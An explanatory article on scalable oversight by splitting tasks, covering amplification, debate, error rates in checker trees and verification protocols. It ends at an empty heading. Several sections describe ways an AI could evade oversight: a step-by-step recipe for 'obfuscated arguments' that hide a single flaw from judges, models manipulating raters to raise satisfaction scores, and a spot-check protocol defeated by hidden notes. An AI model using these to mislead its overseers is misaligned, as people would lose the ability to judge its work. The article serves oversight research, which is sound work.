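# Splitting Tasks for Human Oversight: The Growth in Checks and the Loss of Context

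## Splitting a task so that people can oversee it

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that people look at what the system has produced and judge whether it is good. Developers use those judgments to train models, and whoever commissioned the work uses them to decide whether to act on it. The judgments are useful only if the person can tell good work from bad. AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant for cases where a single person can't. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a session from a 2023 course on AI safety, describes one family of these methods, task decomposition, in which people divide a task and each person handles a small part.

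### Why a person may be unable to judge the work

Sometimes there is too much material for a person to review. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by central banks). The question itself can also be too big to show anyone, for example when it is about a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky.

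Expertise is a separate obstacle, since even a reader with unlimited patience may not know what a mistake would look like. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists machine code, corporate computer networks and folded proteins among the things that people struggle to assess. Time is another obstacle, because skilled reviewers have few hours to spare and some consequences arrive long after the verdict is needed. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) notes that anyone who judged public transit designs by their results would wait about ten years for each data point.

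When people can't judge the work itself, they may instead judge something easier that tends to go along with it. Christiano and colleagues mention user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A model trained hard to raise satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings. Besides letting some bad work through, poor judgement used as a training signal can teach a model to produce work that merely looks good.

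Checking a task is often easier than doing it. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. The example comes from *What we do and why* (2019), an update by Ought, the non-profit that did much of the early experimental work on dividing tasks. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that checking is easier, but they concede that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions unless the answer comes with an explanation that the user can examine.

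Even if a task is easier to check than to do, it can still be too hard to check. Splitting it is meant to solve this, but helps with some obstacles more than others. Splitting deals with length almost automatically, because a piece can always be shorter. It makes up for missing expertise only if the pieces are also simpler, because a layman who can't follow a hundred pages of structural mechanics can't follow a page and a half of it either. Splitting also saves each reviewer time by sharing the work among more people, but the total hours may not fall.

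### A report in 64 pieces

Suppose an AI system has written a 100-page technical report on whether an old road bridge can carry heavier lorries, and the town council that owns the bridge must decide whether to accept the conclusion. None of the councillors is an engineer or has a free week to study the report. The council divides it into four chapters of 25 pages: the condition of the steel, the expected traffic, the calculation of strength, and the cost of repairs. It then divides each chapter into four sections of about six pages, and each section into four passages of about a page and a half. This produces 64 passages, three levels below the whole report.

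The result is a *task tree*. Its root is the whole task, which is to judge whether the report is sound. The *subtasks* are below the root, followed by their own subtasks, and the 64 undivided passages at the bottom are the *leaves*. A *join* is the step that combines the results of several subtasks into the result of the task above them. A *checker* is a person who judges one subtask or one join.

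The checker of a leaf might receive a page that turns forty inspection readings into a table of steel thicknesses, and have to say whether the table follows from the readings. The checker of a join sees only the conclusions of the four passages on corrosion, not the readings, and has to say whether the section's own conclusion follows if all four are right. In an experiment with arguments about film reviews, Ought (2020) gave participants much the same task, asking them to assume that the supporting claims were true and then say how likely the main claim was. A report can have 64 correct leaves and still reach a wrong conclusion that they don't support.

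*Factored cognition* means doing a hard intellectual task by dividing it into small subtasks and giving each to someone who knows little about the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an introductory guide, describes the subtasks as "small and mostly independent", and the word "mostly" is important. *Factored generation* is using this method to produce an answer, and *factored evaluation* is using it to judge an answer that someone else produced. In Ought's grammar exercise, a participant in factored generation lists all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation sees two proposed answers and picks the better one. The council's tree is factored evaluation, since the bridge report already exists. It would have been factored generation if 64 people had each written a page and a half of the report and others had assembled the pages.

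### Three proposals that rely on division

*Iterated amplification*, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, starts with a person and a model, neither of which can do the task. The person receives a question, thinks of a helpful subquestion, and passes it to a copy of the model. After several rounds, the person uses the subanswers to write an answer. The developers then train the model to give by itself the answers that the person and the copies gave together, and repeat the process with the improved model as assistant. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the combination as Amp(M), meaning a person who answers with access to a model M. Training M to imitate Amp(M) improves M, which in turn improves Amp(M). The loop only requires the copies to help a little each time. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of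 the person, although nobody ever assembles the team. *AGISF Week 4* gives the example of someone who knows no theoretical physics and gets a question about supersymmetry, along with a hundred assistants who have fifteen minutes each. If that isn't enough, every assistant gets a hundred assistants too, which puts ten thousand people on the bottom level.

For a realistic task, Christiano and colleagues sketch a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The person then divides the question about usefulness into which routes and groups of passengers each design serves well or badly, how much capacity it offers, and how often the service will break down. Combining the answers takes value judgements as well as logic, such as how to weigh a cheaper ticket against a slower journey, and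 the hope is that the model will learn to make these judgements too. The paper's experiments instead used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program took the place of the person. Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments provide no evidence on whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

*Recursive reward modelling*, from Leike and colleagues, splits up the task of evaluating an AI agent's work. In ordinary reward modelling, people give feedback on what the agent does, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well with the reward model. The recursive version gives the person providing feedback assistants, which developers train in the same way on easier tasks. Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes fantasy novels. To rate a novel unaided,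 the user would have to read all of it. Instead, assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace the development of the characters and assess the flow of the prose, and the user rates the book using their reports. This divides the work by aspect, whereas the council example divided it by stretches of pages. The division has to cover every aspect, because if the user forgets to have one assessed, the new agent could do anything with it. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by an assistant lead to larger ones by the agent whose work it helps to assess. The question matters more as the chain of assistants grows longer, because the user does a smaller share of the evaluation at each step.

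In *debate*, proposed by Irving and colleagues, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the one that said the most true and useful things. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali; the first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show to anyone, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters are strong and each picks the best available reply, that path is evidence about the whole tree. With the bridge report, one debater would pick out a passage as the weakest, the other would defend it, and the judge would read little else. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting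 a lie, and Irving and colleagues call whether this is so an empirical question. Researchers are still testing debate. In one set-up in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters defend opposing statements for three rounds, neither may concede, and a judge then names the winner.

### Ought and its question

The three papers of 2018 largely assumed that people could do hard intellectual work in small pieces. Ought, a non-profit in San Francisco, set out to test this assumption. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had trained as a cognitive scientist, and its board included Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the amplification and debate papers. In an early progress update, Ought asked whether people can answer difficult questions by breaking the thinking into small pieces for "individual agents who don't know the big picture". Ought (2018) added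 the link to oversight, describing pieces that need hardly any context and that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. Models at the time could not do open-ended reasoning, so Ought recruited people for the roles it expected models to take over later.

There were reasons to doubt that splitting tasks would work. *AGISF Week 4* mentions the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs guided by strong players. The match is weak evidence because every member of the team could see the whole board, so it tested pooling opinions more than dividing a task. The summary adds that some tasks consist of steps that must be done in order, but that splitting tasks could still help people check work even if it turned out to be a poor way of producing it.

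Ought itself moved in that direction in March 2019, when it switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. Part of its reasoning was that if experts or models can already give good answers, it makes little sense to rebuild those answers piece by piece when people need to know which ones to trust. Its experiments from 2018 to 2020 had mixed results. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit, its AI research assistant, as a public benefit corporation, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes how Elicit was still adding features for research teams in August 2026.

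### The two costs

*Volume* is the number of separate judgements that overseeing a task requires. An engineer who reads the whole bridge report gives one verdict. With the tree, somebody has to judge each of the 64 leaves and every join above them. Each judgement takes a person's time and is another chance to get something wrong.

The other drawback is lost context. *Global context* is information outside a subtask that changes how a checker should judge it, including the purpose of the whole task. Suppose the table of steel thicknesses gives averages. Averages are good enough for a maintenance budget, but the thinnest point matters most when deciding whether a forty-tonne lorry can cross. A checker who doesn't know what the report is for will pass the table either way, without making a mistake about anything on the page.

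A *boundary error* is a fault that appears only when the results of subtasks are combined. For example, the traffic chapter might correctly give the weight of a single lorry, while the chapter on strength takes that figure as the heaviest load the bridge will ever have to bear, with no allowance for a queue. Both chapters pass when people read them separately. Whoever checks how the two chapters fit together could catch the error, but only if the results they receive still include what the figure stood for.

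If the council cuts the report into smaller pieces, each judgement becomes easier, but there are more judgements to make and each checker sees less of the surrounding text. The council could restore some context by attaching a two-page summary of the whole report to every passage. Someone would then have to check that the summary is accurate, and the 64 checkers would read a total of 128 pages of summary before starting on the report.

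## Theory: how the number of checks and mistakes grows

The council's tree has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 leaves. In general, a tree that splits every task into b parts, d times over, has bᵈ leaves. Each task that was split also needs a join, and there is one such task at the top, b on the next level, then b², and so on. The leaves and joins together come to (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1). For the bridge report, that is (256 − 1)/3 = 85 judgements: 64 leaves, 16 joins for the sections, 4 for the chapters and 1 for the whole report. At five minutes each, they take 425 minutes, or about seven hours of labour.

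Dividing the text once more would cut the passages to less than half a page and raise the total to 341 judgements. The amount of text stays the same, so reading it shouldn't take much longer. But every checker has to read the instructions and work out what the passage is about before judging it, and there would be four times as many joins. At five minutes each, the 341 judgements would take 28 hours.

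The number of judgements also depends on the shape of the tree. The council could get the same 64 passages by halving the report six times, which needs 63 joins, or by dividing it into eight parts and each part into eight again, which needs only nine. With one judgement for each passage and each join, the first tree takes 127 judgements and the second takes 73. But in the second tree, the checker of each join has to decide whether a conclusion follows from eight others instead of two.

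### Why sound reports fail

Suppose the council follows the *weakest-link rule* and accepts the report only if the checkers judge every step sound. This rule suits a bridge, since one wrong table of steel thicknesses can invalidate the conclusion. Suppose also that the report is sound, that each checker gives the right verdict 98% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, so that one wrong verdict makes another neither more nor less likely. The report passes only if all 85 verdicts are right, and the chance of that is 0.98⁸⁵, or about 18%. On average, 1.7 of the 85 checkers will object to a sound step.

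For 95% of sound reports to pass, only about one judgement in 1,700 (0.06%) could be wrong. Better instructions might halve a 2% error rate, but that would raise the pass rate to only 43%.

The 18% figure depends on mistakes being spread evenly. If some reports go to careless checkers and others to careful ones, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer reports and more sound reports pass. In the extreme case, where every mistake falls on the same 2% of reports, the other 98% pass.

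The same multiplication applies when a person or model produces an answer in parts. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, work through arithmetic problems step by step. With a single chain of operations, accuracy fell from 66% to 39% to 17% as the nesting increased from one level to three. With functions that each called the previous one twice, so that the number of steps grew exponentially, accuracy fell from 22% to 6% to 1%. Working in steps still beat answering directly at every depth. In the single-chain problems, the share of individual steps that GPT-3 got wrong also rose, from 34% to 80%, so the decline was not only due to small errors adding up.

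### Objecting to sound work and missing flaws

Now suppose one passage in the report is wrong. The checker of that passage has a 2% chance of missing the flaw, whether the tree has 85 judgements or 8,500, because the other checkers never see the passage. They can only add false alarms, so a larger number of judgements mainly causes more false rejections.

A single figure such as "98% right" doesn't show how often checkers object to sound steps and how often they miss faulty ones. Lenient checkers who objected to only 0.2% of sound steps would pass 84% of sound reports. A council that looked only at this pass rate would prefer them, even if they missed 20% of faulty steps.

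The council could loosen the rule to accept any report with no more than three objections. With the original checkers, 91% of sound reports would then pass, but so would 77% of reports with one real flaw, because the correct objection counts as one of the three allowed. Economists have studied the same trade-off in votes on a single proposal. In a model by Sah and Stiglitz, which Li and Hai (2026) build on in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, requiring unanimity keeps out bad proposals but also rejects good ones, and permissive rules do the reverse. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The rule should be stricter when false acceptances do more harm, as they presumably do for a bridge.

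It takes fewer judgements to get a second opinion on each objection and reject the step only if both checkers object. This adds fewer than two judgements to a sound report on average, and 97% of sound reports pass. But a real flaw survives if either checker misses it, so the chance of this rises from 2% to just under 4%.

The council might also send each objection back to the report's author for correction. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when this helps. Let p be the share of steps that are initially correct, c the chance that a checker catches a faulty step, r the chance that the author then fixes it, f the chance that a checker objects to a sound step, and b (here not the branching of the tree) the chance that the author then damages it. Checking improves the work only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. If 2% of the steps are faulty and the checkers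 misjudge 2% of faulty steps and 2% of sound ones, half of all objections are mistaken. Checking then helps only if the author is more likely to fix a faulty step after a correct objection than to damage a sound step after a mistaken one.

### Asking three checkers

*Ensembling* means giving the same judgement to several checkers and combining their answers, as Ought did in its 2020 experiment. If each of three checkers is wrong with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a). The first term is the probability that all three are wrong, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. For a = 2%, the result is about 0.12%. With that error rate at each step, 90% of sound reports pass, and the checking takes 255 judgements and 21 hours.

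| Arrangement | Judgements for a sound report | Sound reports that pass | Reports with one flaw that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker per step, no objections allowed | 85 | 18% | 0.4% |
| One checker per step, up to three objections allowed | 85 | 91% | 77% |
| Second opinion on each objection | about 87 | 97% | 4% |
| Majority of three on every step | 255 | 90% | 0.1% |

The 0.4% in the first row is misleadingly low. When the checker assigned to a flawed passage misses the flaw, the report usually fails anyway because another checker wrongly objects to a sound passage. Once the council dismisses those false alarms, the chance of missing a flaw returns to 2%. Taking the majority of three checkers reduces both missed flaws and false alarms, which neither of the arrangements with fewer checks does.

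Majority voting only works if checkers are right more often than not about the step in question. Suppose 60% of checkers miss a subtle flaw. A majority of three will miss it 65% of the time, and larger panels do worse. Even if checkers were right 98% of the time across all steps, voting would still lower the chance of catching this flaw.

The verdicts must also be combined with almost no errors. Schulman (2003) discusses this for circuits in which a gate takes the majority of three copies of a computation. John von Neumann had noted that this method can't give reliable results if the gate fails at least one time in six. When the checkers are accurate, the combining step must be much more reliable than that. If a coordinator reads the three verdicts and reports the wrong result 2% of the time, the final error rate is 2.1%, slightly worse than that of one checker. A simple count avoids this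 problem, but a discussion in which someone sums up the panel's view may not.

### When checkers make the same mistake

The figures for ensembling assume that three checkers of the same passage make mistakes independently, but they may all misread the same ambiguous sentence. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as a hidden "shared failure" that occasionally occurs and raises every checker's error rate at once.

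To apply such a model to the bridge report, suppose each checker is still wrong 2% of the time, but half of those mistakes come from passages that mislead every checker. A majority of three then passes 41% of sound reports instead of 90%, so much of the gain disappears. Adding more checkers barely helps, because even a thousand per passage would all fail on the misleading 1% of passages, and only about 43% of sound reports (0.99⁸⁵) would pass.

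Shared mistakes can also come from what the checkers receive. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes this point about AI systems built in stages, where running several copies of the last stage can't make up for an error they all inherit from an earlier one. If three people check a join in the bridge report against the same summary of the traffic chapter, and that summary has the wrong figure, all three will approve the join.

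Most of the recent measurements come from panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task that resembles checking a join. The number of effective votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for another panel, in which ten judges were equivalent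 to 3.5 independent ones.

Kohli also reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on the three sets of sentences. So people seem to share fewer mistakes than these models do, though their mistakes are far from independent. Some of the shared mistakes may be defensible readings, because "right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 people, and two thirds of the sentence pairs came from the groups on which those people disagreed moderately or a lot.

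### A million steps without an error

Dividing a task into very small steps did work in one experiment, which used voting to correct mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, called a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, separately for each move. In each call, the model received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position.

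MAKER kept asking for answers to each step until one answer had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were longer than 750 tokens (fragments of words) or in the wrong format, since both tended to go with confused reasoning. It completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Without voting, a run with one mistake per thousand moves would be expected to make about a thousand errors.

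Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). When p is 99.9%, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about a thousand times less likely. A task a thousand times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger to be equally reliable. If c is the price of one answer and s the number of steps, the expected cost of the whole task is approximately

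c × s × k / (2p − 1).

The k needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of s, so the total work grows as s ln s, only a little faster than the task itself.

Under the formula, limiting each call to one move also keeps the cost down. If each call handled m moves, all m would have to be right for its answer to count as a correct vote, and the cost would rise by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p at 99.9%, calls of 1,000 moves would make the task 2.7 times as expensive, and calls of 10,000 moves would make it about 22,000 times as expensive.

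This kind of voting would also suit the council. If each step needs a lead of two votes, the first two checkers settle most steps, and more are needed only when those two disagree. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, 97% of sound reports would pass after about 177 judgements, which is more reliable than a fixed majority of three and takes fewer judgements.

The steps of the puzzle were unusually easy to specify, however. Meyerson and colleagues prompted the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if that disk hadn't just moved, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The position of the disks was all the context a step needed. Each step also had exactly one right answer, so the program could count votes by looking for identical text, and the researchers could measure the error rate in advance on 10,000 random steps. They describe the experiment as a test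 of execution and leave open how widely other tasks can be divided like this. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own summary, also calls it execution of "a known plan". In a preliminary experiment, a version of the system that chose how to divide the task itself reached 95% on multiplying six-digit numbers, but multiplication also has a definite answer.

The mistakes were also mostly random slips. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong in both. However, when Li and Hai had 28 models check facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to misleading questions, asking one model again usually produced the same mistake, and a majority vote of three answers from the same model was hardly better than a single answer. Judging whether a passage in an engineering report is sound is surely closer to their tasks than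 to moving disks.

Even the puzzle had one step that took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and made an illegal move. Two of these answers described the resulting position differently, so they counted as votes for different answers. Checkers who can only answer "sound" or "unsound" don't have this protection, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

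MAKER is an example of factored generation, and no human oversaw the moves. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that steps with a narrow purpose are easier to audit, which is plausible for individual steps. But even at ten seconds per move, a person would need about 2,900 hours to check them all, so human oversight of a task this size would require a way to check only part of it.

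## Theory: checking only part of the tree

There are three ways to avoid having people judge a whole tree. Developers can train a model to make most of the judgements, an opponent can direct people to the step it disputes, or people can check steps at random. Each method saves a lot of labour if a particular assumption holds.

### Training a model to judge the lower levels

*Distillation* means training a model to reproduce alone what a larger process does. Suppose the council had thousands of bridge reports to judge. People could judge a sample of passages from different reports, and developers could train a model to predict their verdicts. People would then judge a sample of sections using the model's verdicts on the passages, and developers would train the model to predict those verdicts too. After two more rounds, one for chapters and one for whole reports, the model would judge a report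 in a single step.

Iterated amplification uses this kind of training to add one level to the tree in each round, as the researcher Beth Barnes explains in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI. A binary tree of depth 99 has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 nodes, or about 10³⁰, but takes only about 99 rounds of training. If each round needed 10,000 human judgements, people would make about a million in total.

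This only works if errors don't build up from round to round. Suppose the model makes a new mistake one time in a million at each level, and an answer is wrong whenever either of its two subanswers is wrong. The error rate then roughly doubles with each round. After 19 rounds, when the tree has about a million nodes, the model is right only 35% of the time. A million people who each did one step with the same error rate would be right just as often, so distillation saves labour but doesn't make the result more reliable.

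Errors stay small if each round also corrects some. For example, the person can get every subanswer three times and take the majority. If the mistakes are independent and new ones arise at a rate of 1%, the overall error rate settles at about 1.1%, no matter how many rounds follow. But Li and Hai found that a model usually repeats its mistakes when asked again, so three copies of the same model are unlikely to provide this protection.

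### Letting an opponent choose the path

In a debate about the bridge report, the opponent names the chapter it thinks is wrong, then a section of that chapter, then a passage of that section. People judge whether the report's conclusion follows from the four chapters, the named chapter from its sections, and the named section from its passages, and whether the named passage is sound. They make 4 of the 85 judgements that a full check needs. Dividing every passage once more would add one judgement to the debate and 256 to the full check. Ought's early experiments also followed a single branch.

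Fewer judgements also mean fewer false alarms. If checkers are right 98% of the time, 92% of sound reports pass all four judgements, whereas only 18% would pass all 85. If the opponent leads checkers to a real flaw, they miss it only 2% of the time. However, an opponent trying to get a sound report rejected will pick the passage people are most likely to misread, so the 92% is too optimistic.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a software example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system has written a large change to a program, and a second claims that one of the functions returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second objects to a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system uses a different version. The human judge only has to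 look up which version the production system uses.

Irving and colleagues proved that, in principle, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to a polynomial amount of work can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, even if it needs exponentially many steps. For example, the debaters might disagree about how many primes there are in an enormous range of numbers. The judge adds and subtracts as they narrow down the disagreement, then checks whether a single number is prime. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

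*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript that the judge has to look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. One debater writes out the judge's calculation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that.

All of this assumes that an honest opponent can find the flaw. In the PSPACE theorem, the debaters can always find it because they have unlimited computing power. If an opponent can detect that the bridge report is wrong but can't locate the error, it can only guess, and it will reach a single flawed passage one time in 64.

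### Checking at random

Random spot checks don't need an opponent, but they are poor at finding a single flaw. If one of the 64 passages is wrong, ten checks have a 16% chance of finding it (10/64). For a 95% chance, the council would have to check 61 passages, which is almost as much work as reading them all.

Random checks work much better when a wrong conclusion requires many wrong passages. If 16 of the 64 passages are wrong, ten checks find at least one of them 96% of the time. The size of the tree then hardly matters. If a wrong conclusion requires at least 5% of the leaves to be wrong, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a wrong leaf when the conclusion is wrong, even in a tree with a billion leaves.

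Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, base a method on this. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers that go into it change. An AI system has to commit to a full list of these answers and prove that they lead to its result, and the checker samples about 1/ε answers from the list. The checker saves the system's state and restores it before each question, to keep the system from adapting its answers to earlier questions. This fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, introduced the robustness condition, but its protocols need more work from the checker.

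Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations with between 256 and 67 million answers. The checker looked up a median of about 76 answers, and a false result had at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing. For 76 random checks to be that reliable, about 30% of the answers must be wrong whenever the result is wrong. The answers came from a small program that classifies images of handwritten digits. Unlike an engineering report, the computation was a precisely specified circuit.

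Their motivating example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and decides which laws the company has broken. This computation may not be robust, since a single incriminating email might determine the answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to deal with evasive or ambiguous answers, but one problem remained, which they call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often build an argument so long that neither side can find the fatal error in it.

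To build one, the debater starts with a wrong answer and looks for a related claim that has about an even chance of being true. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and must support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater asserts the claim, asserts that the answer follows from it, and defends each assertion in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let F be a false answer, for example that the bridge can carry the lorries, and let A be a claim that neither debater can settle. The debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and nobody knows which.

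To defend "A", the debater picks another uncertain claim, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Together these imply A. The debater defends "if A, then F" in the same way, using a third claim, C. Again, exactly one of the resulting four assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Six rounds produce 64 assertions, only one of which is false.

The honest debater knows that F is false, and therefore that one of the 64 assertions is false, but can only say that each has a 1 in 64 chance of being the false one. Whichever assertion the judge examines will probably be true, and the dishonest debater can then claim that the argument has held up.

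Arguments of this kind are hard to reject because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The honest debater says that it has prime factors, citing a test that shows this and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater can't say which of these two claims is wrong unless they can factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step of the honest proof must be wrong, without saying which.

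Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments had about 30 statements each, even with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters' probabilities for individual statements were also close, and the widest gap was between 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement, which Barnes and Christiano consider "probably unreasonable".

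An expert may have good reason to distrust the dishonest argument. In the comments on the post, Barnes gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that a certain approach will get messy. But this feeling comes from experience, and the expert may not be able to turn it into steps that a layperson can check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments in which random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. In the hard cases, then, debate is no better than spot checks. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. Distillation has a similar problem. Barnes explains that a tree may contain questions the model can't answer, and that people can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. *An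 alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety argument based on debate would need.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

One way around the problem is to have the debaters write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives rules for such a debate under which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that this method can work with a single human judgement, but the AI systems still have to work through the whole tree, which is usually too large.

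*Prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and other colleagues, again follows a single path through the tree, but the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part, claims that the estimate for it is too high, too low or about right, and divides that part further. The two repeat this until they reach a part that a person can judge.

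The prover earns points by exposing inconsistencies in the estimator's estimates. Suppose the estimator gave the bridge report's chapter on strength a 60% chance of being right, but its estimates for the chapter's four sections imply 80%. A prover that had called the 60% too low gains points in proportion to the difference, and one that had called it too high loses them. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses. At the bottom of the tree, the person's verdict replaces the estimates. Points at lower levels count for more, so that an honest prover that eventually exposes a false estimate makes up for all its earlier losses.

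Now suppose the report is false because of one wrong passage, and neither system can locate it. The estimator labels the report false and gives each chapter a 25% chance of containing the flaw. It gives each section of the chosen chapter about 6%, and each passage of the chosen section about 1.6%. The person who checks the final passage will probably find it sound, as the estimator predicted. The prover would gain points on average only if it could predict the flaw's location better than the estimator.

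The main theorem has two parts. First, if the prover can answer every question that comes up and its argument is stable (explained below), it can guarantee itself a certain average score by being honest, whatever the estimator does. Second, for every prover, honest or not, some estimator limits the prover's average score to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover. A prover trained to get the highest score should therefore learn to answer nearly all questions correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in each individual debate.

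One practical obstacle is the estimator's computation, which includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each step. This factor is about 4,000 for four parts and 17 million for eight. Another obstacle is that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the true answers to construct the estimator in their proof, and nobody has these in practice. So the proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it.

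### Stability and what it excludes

A step of an argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each of its parts is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold even if the mistakes occur in the most harmful combination. The definition comes from a July 2026 revision that corrected an error in the original preprint's main theorem.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we accept the majority finding. A quarter of the favourable studies must be wrong to overturn this conclusion. In the worst case, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are correlated so that exactly a quarter of these studies are wrong every time. The conclusion is then certain to be wrong, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

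Under the weakest-link rule, ρ equals the number of parts. If every report has exactly one wrong chapter out of four, and each chapter is equally likely to be wrong, then each chapter is wrong 25% of the time and the report is wrong every time, so ρ is 4. Over d levels, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρᵈ. For the bridge report this is 4³ = 64, which is also the number of passages, so the protocol saves no work over checking every passage.

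The condition therefore excludes arguments that fail if any step fails, such as mathematical proofs and probably most engineering calculations. A prover with only an unstable argument for a true answer loses on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. They suggest using software to verify the mathematical parts.

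Barnes was less convinced that this solves the original problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, since judges could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have found more stable arguments by relying on independent lines of evidence.

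### A lower limit on the number of checks

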